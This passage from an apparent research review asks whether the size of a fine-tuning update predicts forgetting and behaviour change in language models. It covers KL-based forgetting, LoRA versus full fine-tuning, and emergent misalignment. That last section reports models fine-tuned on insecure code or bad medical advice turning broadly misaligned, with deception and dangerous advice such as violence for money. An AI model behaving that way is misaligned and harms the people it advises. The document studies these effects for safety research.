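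| Model and new task | SFT on its own initial answers, loss / KL | SFT on outside answers, loss / KL | GRPO, loss / KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction following | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction following | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
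| Qwen2.5-1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

Across all 18 pairs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. Much of this weakness comes from combining tasks with very different KL values. Within each task, the correlation was 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both general knowledge and Countdown. A KL of 71 nats on Countdown came with no forgetting, while 3 nats on general knowledge came with a loss of 14 points, so no single curve could fit both tasks.

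The high correlations within tasks mostly reflect the gap between GRPO and SFT. KL was a poor predictor of which kind of SFT caused more forgetting. The model with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six comparisons between the two kinds.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the relationship on training that teaches facts instead of skills. They trained models on documents from either KUP, a set of synthetic news stories, or BioASQ, a biomedical collection. For each combination of model and documents, they compared six training methods by their average per-token KL on the training text:

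| Model | Training documents | Correlation with loss on IFEval | Correlation with loss on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is based on only six models, so it would need an absolute value above about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none does. The study gives little support to the KL claim, but the negative correlations do not rule it out.

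Padmanabhan and colleagues designed their method, DiSC, around the idea that a small KL divergence prevents forgetting. DiSC hides the first part of a document from the model and trains the model to match the probabilities that a frozen copy gives when given the whole document. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they compared versions that lost no more than about 5 points on each of instruction following, mathematics and programming. DiSC reached 44.2% on questions about the news stories, compared with 36.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

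Adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning worked less well. The same Qwen model scored 49.9% on mathematics before fine-tuning on the same news stories, 24.5% after fine-tuning without the penalty, and 27.6% after fine-tuning with it. Llama's instruction-following score was lower with the penalty than without it. Penalizing KL divergence may therefore be a weak way to prevent forgetting even though KL divergence predicts it, at least at the penalty strength tested.

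### KL on the old task

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that KL on new prompts is the wrong quantity. They prove a limit based on old prompts instead. For a right-or-wrong reward, it can be written as

$$\text{accuracy lost on the old task} \le \sqrt{K/2}$$

Here K is the whole-response forward KL on the old task, from the model before the new training to the model after it. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions with a given KL. If K is 0.02 nats, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. If K is 2 nats, the limit is 100 points, which doesn't rule out any fall in accuracy. The KL over a long response can easily exceed 2 nats, so the guarantee is useful only for very small changes.

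Their experiments also show that models trained with RL can forget substantially. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept images as well as text, on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. The table shows the average accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model just after it learned each task and at the end of the sequence.

| Training method | Just after learning | At the end | Fall |
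|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on new prompts | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO, another RL method | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| CPO, their own method | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

Luo and colleagues conclude from models of three sizes that a KL penalty on new prompts limits learning without reliably reducing forgetting. In this model, however, the penalty reduced forgetting by about 40% and learning by less than one point. KL on new prompts seems to be a useful but imperfect substitute for KL on old ones.

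CPO penalises movement in the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Protecting an equal number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the benefit depended on which weights were protected. KL on old tasks was much lower with CPO than with GSPO, as the theorem suggests, but a comparison of two methods cannot show how well old-task KL predicts forgetting in general.

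A large KL on old prompts does not necessarily mean the model has forgotten anything, because it may only have changed its wording. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued training with RL. The RL model had a larger forward KL from the base on the old benchmarks than the SFT model did, but kept more of its old abilities. Since RL started from the SFT model, it may have restored some abilities that SFT had weakened.

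Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that RL preserves the base model's circuits, the groups of internal parts that produce an answer. They identified the attention heads that mattered for chemistry questions in each model. The SFT model's circuit contained about 52% of the heads in the base model's circuit, and the RL model's contained about 68%. Random selections of the same sizes would have contained 46% and 51%, so RL preserved more even after accounting for chance. But these heads matter for chemistry, which is close to the new task, and preserving them does not explain why the RL model remained good at common sense or programming.

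### When KL on new prompts should predict forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation for why KL on the new task predicts losses elsewhere. The Fisher approximation suggests one for small updates. The same update produces the KL on new prompts and the KL on old prompts, which differ only because each set of prompts has its own Fisher matrix. If both sets depend on many of the same directions in weight space, an update that changes the answers to one will usually change the answers to the other. The two KLs might then rise together under different training methods, for a fixed base model, new task and set of old abilities. Consistent with this, Shenfeld and colleagues found that in ParityMNIST, training steps with a larger KL change on digits also pointed more towards higher loss on clothing.

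It would also explain why KL and forgetting correlate better within each task than across tasks in Chen and colleagues' results. Each new task has a different Fisher matrix, so the same KL can come with very different effects on old prompts.

KL divergence on new-task prompts should fail to predict forgetting when two updates change the model equally on the new task but differently on the old one. Suppose one weight affects both tasks, another affects only the new task, and the new task is equally sensitive to both weights. Moving either weight by 0.1 gives the same KL on new prompts, but only moving the shared weight can cause forgetting.

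A single KL value also cannot predict which abilities will decline. When Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the news stories in the ordinary way, it lost 25.4 points on mathematics, 14.9 on instruction following and 9.2 on programming. It lost only 1.9 on graduate-level science questions and gained 0.9 on a test of reasoning about stories. The largest losses were in abilities that the developer's post-training had improved most. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier improvement and the later loss ranged from 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and was 0.56 for Qwen3-8B.

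Fine-tuning may partly return a model to its state before post-training, which can improve some abilities. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 56.5% before post-training and 47.4% after. Fine-tuning on news stories raised the score to 53.9% but lowered the model's instruction-following score by 10 points.

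## Tests of whether a larger update means a larger change in behaviour

Fine-tuning can cause forgetting and can also add behaviour that nobody trained for. The most direct way to test whether either change grows with update size is to measure the change and the update size in the same models. Few researchers have set out to do this, but several experiments on other questions provide the measurements.

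### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that appears outside the subject of the training data and does not come from a loss of ability. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect of narrow training when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure programs. The examples included no statement of harmful intent, but about 20% of the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming were misaligned, and some suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Later researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice and other harmful text.

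An update of very low rank, which changes the weights in only a few directions, can be enough to cause a broad change in behaviour. According to Domingues and colleagues, Turner and colleagues (2025) induced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that 10.4% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers were misaligned after rank-1 training on the insecure code. These results don't show that a small update is enough, because a rank-1 update can still move the weights a long way.

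The rate of misalignment is a rough measure of behavioural change. Most studies measure it with a small set of questions, and the result depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the thresholds. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with almost the same misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions differed widely in which kinds of misbehaviour they showed. When a study compares update size with change in behaviour, both quantities are therefore uncertain.

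For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same settings and random seed. The controls showed almost no emergent misalignment. Both models in each pair had the same training pressure, measured in steps, so the difference in misalignment came from the content of the answers.

Small details of the data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect was due to response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths but kept the meaning, further training could repeatedly switch the models between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

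### Why training finds the broad solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues report that a model can reach a low loss on harmful examples with a smaller weight norm by becoming harmful in general than by becoming harmful only on the training subject. To confine the harm to that subject, they had to add a KL penalty that kept the model's behaviour on other subjects close to the original. In their comparison, the larger update changed behaviour on fewer subjects.

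Some of that extra length is expected. The penalty adds requirements to the training, and the shortest update that meets all the requirements can't be shorter than the shortest one that meets only some of them. Keeping a behavioural change narrow may therefore require a larger weight update, because the model has to learn both the new behaviour and where not to use it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning schedule on one dataset. They found no strong run that stayed better aligned on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with the broad solution being easier to reach, though such a run may still exist. They also found that the model's internal activations before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.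 The size of the update is a single number for the whole model, so it cannot predict such differences between questions.

### The same data with LoRA and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. They sampled answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used, and a judge model scored each answer for alignment and coherence. In their main comparison, the instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after rank-32 LoRA and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning.

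They also compared how the two methods changed the model's internal activations. They took the average difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers, which gives a "misalignment direction", and measured the cosine of the angle between this direction and the shift that training had caused. The table gives results for several ranks, with single runs for full fine-tuning:

| Training | Misaligned answers | Insecure code | Cosine with misalignment direction |
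|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% | – |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 9.9% | −0.10 |

Full fine-tuning shifted the activations 1.75 times as far as rank-1 LoRA did but produced almost no misaligned answers, so the larger internal change came with the smaller change in broad behaviour. However, distance in activations need not match distance in weights.

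Total size is so uninformative partly because it mostly measures drift common to every model. Squaring a cosine gives the share of the squared length that lies along a direction, so only about 3% of the squared rank-1 shift lay along the misalignment direction. By contrast, 56% to 64% of the squared shift pointed back towards the pretrained model, whether Drake and Eberstadt trained the instruction-tuned model on insecure or secure code, and with either method.

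Drake and Eberstadt conclude that full fine-tuning is a different kind of operation from LoRA, because full fine-tuning gave a negative cosine and no LoRA rank they tried did. But full fine-tuning on secure code also gave a negative cosine, so the change of sign seems to be a general effect of full fine-tuning on this model and does not by itself explain what the model learned from insecure code.

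The comparison also does not control for how well each model learned the narrow task. The main LoRA runs used half the learning rate of full fine-tuning, although Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best at about ten times the full fine-tuning rate. The rates of insecure code suggest that the LoRA models had learned the task less well. Undertraining cannot easily explain the low rate of misalignment after full fine-tuning, since Drake and Eberstadt saw no early phase of misalignment during that run and found little misalignment at other learning rates or after more passes through the data. A LoRA run with a higher learning rate would show whether the rank-1 misalignment persists once the model has learned to write insecure code.

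In the 7B and 14B versions of the model, the rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, so the high rate at rank 1 may be specific to the 32B model.

### Holding size down or holding it equal

Drake and Eberstadt tested the effect of distance more directly by adding a penalty to full fine-tuning:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

A larger λ keeps the weights closer to their starting values. The rate of misaligned answers was 0.12% with λ at 0, then 0.75%, 0.62% and 1.12% as λ rose to 0.01. The paper treats all four rates as close to zero and concludes that the length of the update does not explain why full fine-tuning avoided misalignment.

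The rise from one misaligned answer in 800 to nine would be somewhat unlikely by chance, but it is small compared with the LoRA results. More importantly, the strongest penalty also reduced the rate of insecure code from 9.9% to zero. That model's update was short because the model had learned very little, so the result cannot show how a model that learned the task with a short update would behave. Drake and Eberstadt also point out that their experiment started from a model with almost no misalignment, so it could not show whether a penalty would remove existing misalignment.

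Changing the data had a much larger effect. After full fine-tuning on about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice, 22% of the instruction-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1% after training on matched good advice. Adam probably moved the weights by similar distances in both cases, since the method and settings were the same, but only measuring the distances could confirm this.

The medical update also differed in rank from the LoRA updates. Drake and Eberstadt kept only its strongest directions in each matrix, then gradually added more. The misalignment rate rose steadily and approached the full update's rate within the 256 directions they tested. One direction per matrix was enough to cause misalignment when training was restricted to rank 1, but full fine-tuning on medical advice spread the effect over many directions.

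Another experiment held size constant by adding vectors of equal length to a model's activations while it answered questions. Adding the misalignment direction, taken from a different fine-tuned model, led to 3.55% misaligned answers, compared with 0.90% for a random direction, 0.38% for a sentiment direction and 0.55% when nothing was added. These are temporary changes to activations rather than training updates, but they isolate the effect of direction better than any of the training runs.

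### Equal changes in different layers

Zheng and colleagues' study of RL for programming adds to Lee and colleagues' evidence that the size of an update can fail to show where a model has changed. Of the two 32-billion-parameter models they compared, the loose-reward model, whose programs had needed to pass only tests with small inputs, wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory, while the strict-reward model wrote more that gave wrong answers. As a result, both solved a similar share of the hard problems.

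If the squared difference between the models were spread evenly, each of the 64 layers would contain 1.56% of it. The actual distribution was close to this everywhere except in the first two layers, which had changed less. To find which layers controlled the behaviour, Zheng and colleagues built hybrid models with some layers from one model and the rest from the other:

| Layers exchanged | Share of all layers | Effect on the difference in behaviour |
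|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 25% | almost none |
| 48–63 | 25% | almost none |
| 24–31 | 12.5% | about half |
| 16–47 | 50% | all of it, or slightly more |

The middle half of the layers and the outer half contained roughly equal amounts of the weight difference, but the middle half accounted for nearly all the difference in behaviour. The size of the weight changes would therefore have given a developer little help in finding the layers responsible.

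The result concerns only the balance between slow programs and wrong ones. The outer layers may affect other behaviour that the programming tests did not measure, and some of the difference in those layers may be noise from the two RL runs.

### Behaviour that returns while the weights stay edited

Developers sometimes edit a model's weights directly to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary fine-tuning reverses such edits. They used five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit made the models refuse fewer requests, and the other made their answers shorter. They then trained all the weights with either SFT or RL from human feedback, and measured how much of the original behaviour returned and how much the training had undone the edit itself.

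| Edit and later training | Original behaviour recovered | Edit undone |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals, then SFT | 69% | 1.0% |
| Fewer refusals, then RL | 2% | 0.5% |
| Shorter answers, then SFT | 27% | 0.04% |
| Shorter answers, then RL | −3% | 0.01% |

These are averages over the five models, and individual models varied a lot. After SFT, they recovered between 44% and 104% of their lost tendency to refuse. Across all 20 runs, the correlation between recovered behaviour and the share of the edit undone was 0.23, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.32).

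With only 20 runs, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as about 0.6. The pooled figure also mixes two very different edits. Within each edit, SFT had both the higher average recovery and the larger share of the edit undone. But undoing 1% of an edit could hardly restore 69% of a behaviour alone, so the models must have recovered mostly in some other way. Fine-tuning changed the weights more along the edited direction than along random directions, but these changes were almost perpendicular to the ones that would have reversed the edit.

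Glass and colleagues show that a developer cannot confirm that an edit still works by checking that it is still in the weights. Their result does not show that the length of an update is unrelated to behaviour, because they compared behaviour with the reversal of a known edit, not with the update's total length.

In the control runs, the same SFT raised the average refusal rate of unedited models only from 90% to 94%, but raised that of the edited models from 6% to 61%. The data and settings were identical, so the number of steps and the learning rate would not reveal this difference. Only about 0.1% of the examples contained a refusal. SFT puts the most pressure on a model when the training text has low probability under that model, so these few examples probably had a strong effect on the edited models, which rarely refused, and little effect on the unedited ones.

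### Weight norm and output change within one run

Update size is a better guide to behaviour change when the comparison stays within a single training run. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) tracked both weight norm and output change while training LoRA adapters with GRPO on mathematics problems. In some runs, they froze the A matrices at random values and trained only 10,000 to 50,000 entries of the B matrices. They chose these entries either at random or by running a short test to find those with the largest average gradients or squared gradients.

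For each saved copy of the model, they calculated an effective norm:

$$\text{effective norm} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\|B\|$$

In these runs A is random and frozen, so the length of the actual weight update, BA scaled by α/r, is about √2 times the effective norm. This makes the effective norm a good stand-in for weight distance here, but only an approximate one for ordinary LoRA, which also trains A.

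To measure output change, they listed the 25 most probable next tokens in the base model and in the tuned model at each position in 100 problems. They divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one list and subtracted the result from 1. Two lists that share 20 tokens contain 30 different tokens in total, so the output change is 1 − 20/30, or 0.33.

As training continued, ordinary LoRA and the adapters with selected entries moved away from the base model in norm and output. At the same norm, selected entries changed the output more than ordinary LoRA. Randomly chosen entries reached similar norms, but their output change stayed close to zero. This was a fairly direct test of size because Sehanobish and Lovering used a larger α for both kinds of sparse adapter to make up for the small number of trained entries.

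The table compares random entries with those selected by squared gradient. Each cell gives the MATH-500 score and the output change in the final copy.

| Model | Score before training | Random entries, score / output change | Selected entries, score / output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.4 | 18.8 / 0.013 | 42.2 / 0.241 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.6 | 51.0 / 0.027 | 63.2 / 0.196 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 55.2 / 0.020 | 76.0 / 0.122 |
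| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 50.2 / 0.014 | 51.0 / 0.134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.4 | 53.2 / 0.014 | 55.8 / 0.172 |

In the three Qwen models, output change separated the successful adapters from the unsuccessful ones, but norm did not. In the smaller Llama model, though, random entries improved the score nearly as much as the selected ones, with about a tenth of the output change. This may be because Sehanobish and Lovering measured output change only on the text of the problems, and a model's output there can stay almost the same while its answers change. They also reported the score of whichever saved copy did best on the test problems, which could make a small gain look larger.

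Output change predicts gains poorly across models, even among the successful adapters. Qwen2.5-7B gained 22.4 points with an output change of 0.122, while Qwen2.5-3B gained 12.6 points with a change of 0.196.

The gradients may explain why random entries could move without much effect. On the MATH problems, gradients from different SFT steps pointed in similar directions, with average cosines of 0.61 to 0.85 in the three Qwen models. For GRPO, the averages were between −0.03 and 0.04, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. Under GRPO, most entries would then take something close to a random walk, which increases the weight distance but adds little useful change, while a few are pushed consistently in one direction. This is more direct evidence for the earlier suggestion that much of the weight distance in RL is noise.

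The choice of entries mattered less under SFT. After training on general instructions, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 61.6% with random entries and 62.1% with selected ones, up from 53.0%. Norm might therefore be a better guide to behavioural change in SFT than in RL, but Sehanobish and Lovering tracked norm and output together only in their GRPO runs.

### Moving along a fixed direction

Zheng and colleagues provide a cleaner example of distance tracking behaviour. They mixed the weights of their loose-reward and strict-reward models:

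$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{loose}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{strict}}$$

Here α is the position on the line between the two models, not the LoRA constant. Values between 0 and 1 give mixtures of the two, and values outside that range give models on the line beyond one of them. The distance between any two models on this line is proportional to the difference in their α values.

As α increased, steadily fewer programs ran out of time or memory and more gave wrong answers. The trend continued beyond both trained models. At α = 2, correct programs on medium and hard problems ran about 1.14 times as fast as those from the strict-reward model. The sets of hard problems solved by neighbouring models on the line overlapped by more than 80%, but the overlap fell to about 55% for the most distant pairs.

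A total score would have hidden nearly all of this. The share of problems solved hardly changed between α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, but over the full range of α, 47% of the hard problems were solvable at some values and not at others. At values much further out, the models began to run out of tokens before giving a valid answer, so the steady relationship held only within a limited range, which was narrower for the 7B version.

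### Comparing checkpoints, runs and models

These results suggest that size is most useful for comparing copies of one model saved during a single training run. The direction of the update changes relatively little within a run, so a greater distance usually means more of the same change. But ranking the copies by number of training steps would often give the same order. Size is therefore worth measuring only if it predicts something that the number of steps does not, as KL did for the peak in gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

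Even when the order is consistent, a particular behaviour may also not keep increasing. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold reward rose and then fell as KL kept growing. Update size can indicate that a later copy is further from the base model, but only a behavioural test can show whether that copy is better, worse or more misaligned.

Comparisons between runs are much less reliable, even with the same base model and method. Updates to random and selected entries had similar norms but produced very different outputs, and training on real and scrambled preference labels moved the weights equally far in Altaf's comparison. Between LoRA and full fine-tuning, the larger update can come with the smaller change, as it did for activation distance in Drake and Eberstadt's models. Comparisons between base models are less reliable still, because the same norm or output change can accompany very different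 gains. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the weight norms they tested predicted forgetting poorly even in a small network with a single base model.

No experiment described here trains one base model many times to the same level of skill, at a range of weight distances, and then measures its behaviour on unrelated questions. Soligo, Turner and colleagues' comparison of broad and narrow solutions comes closest, but its KL penalty changes the training objective as well as the distance. For emergent misalignment, a useful first step would be to publish the weight distance, KL divergence and misalignment rate for every harmful dataset and its harmless control. Domingues and colleagues' matched pairs would suit this well. Researchers have also induced emergent misalignment with RL, where most of the weight movement may be noise, and the size of the update could relate quite differently to the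 breadth of the behaviour change.
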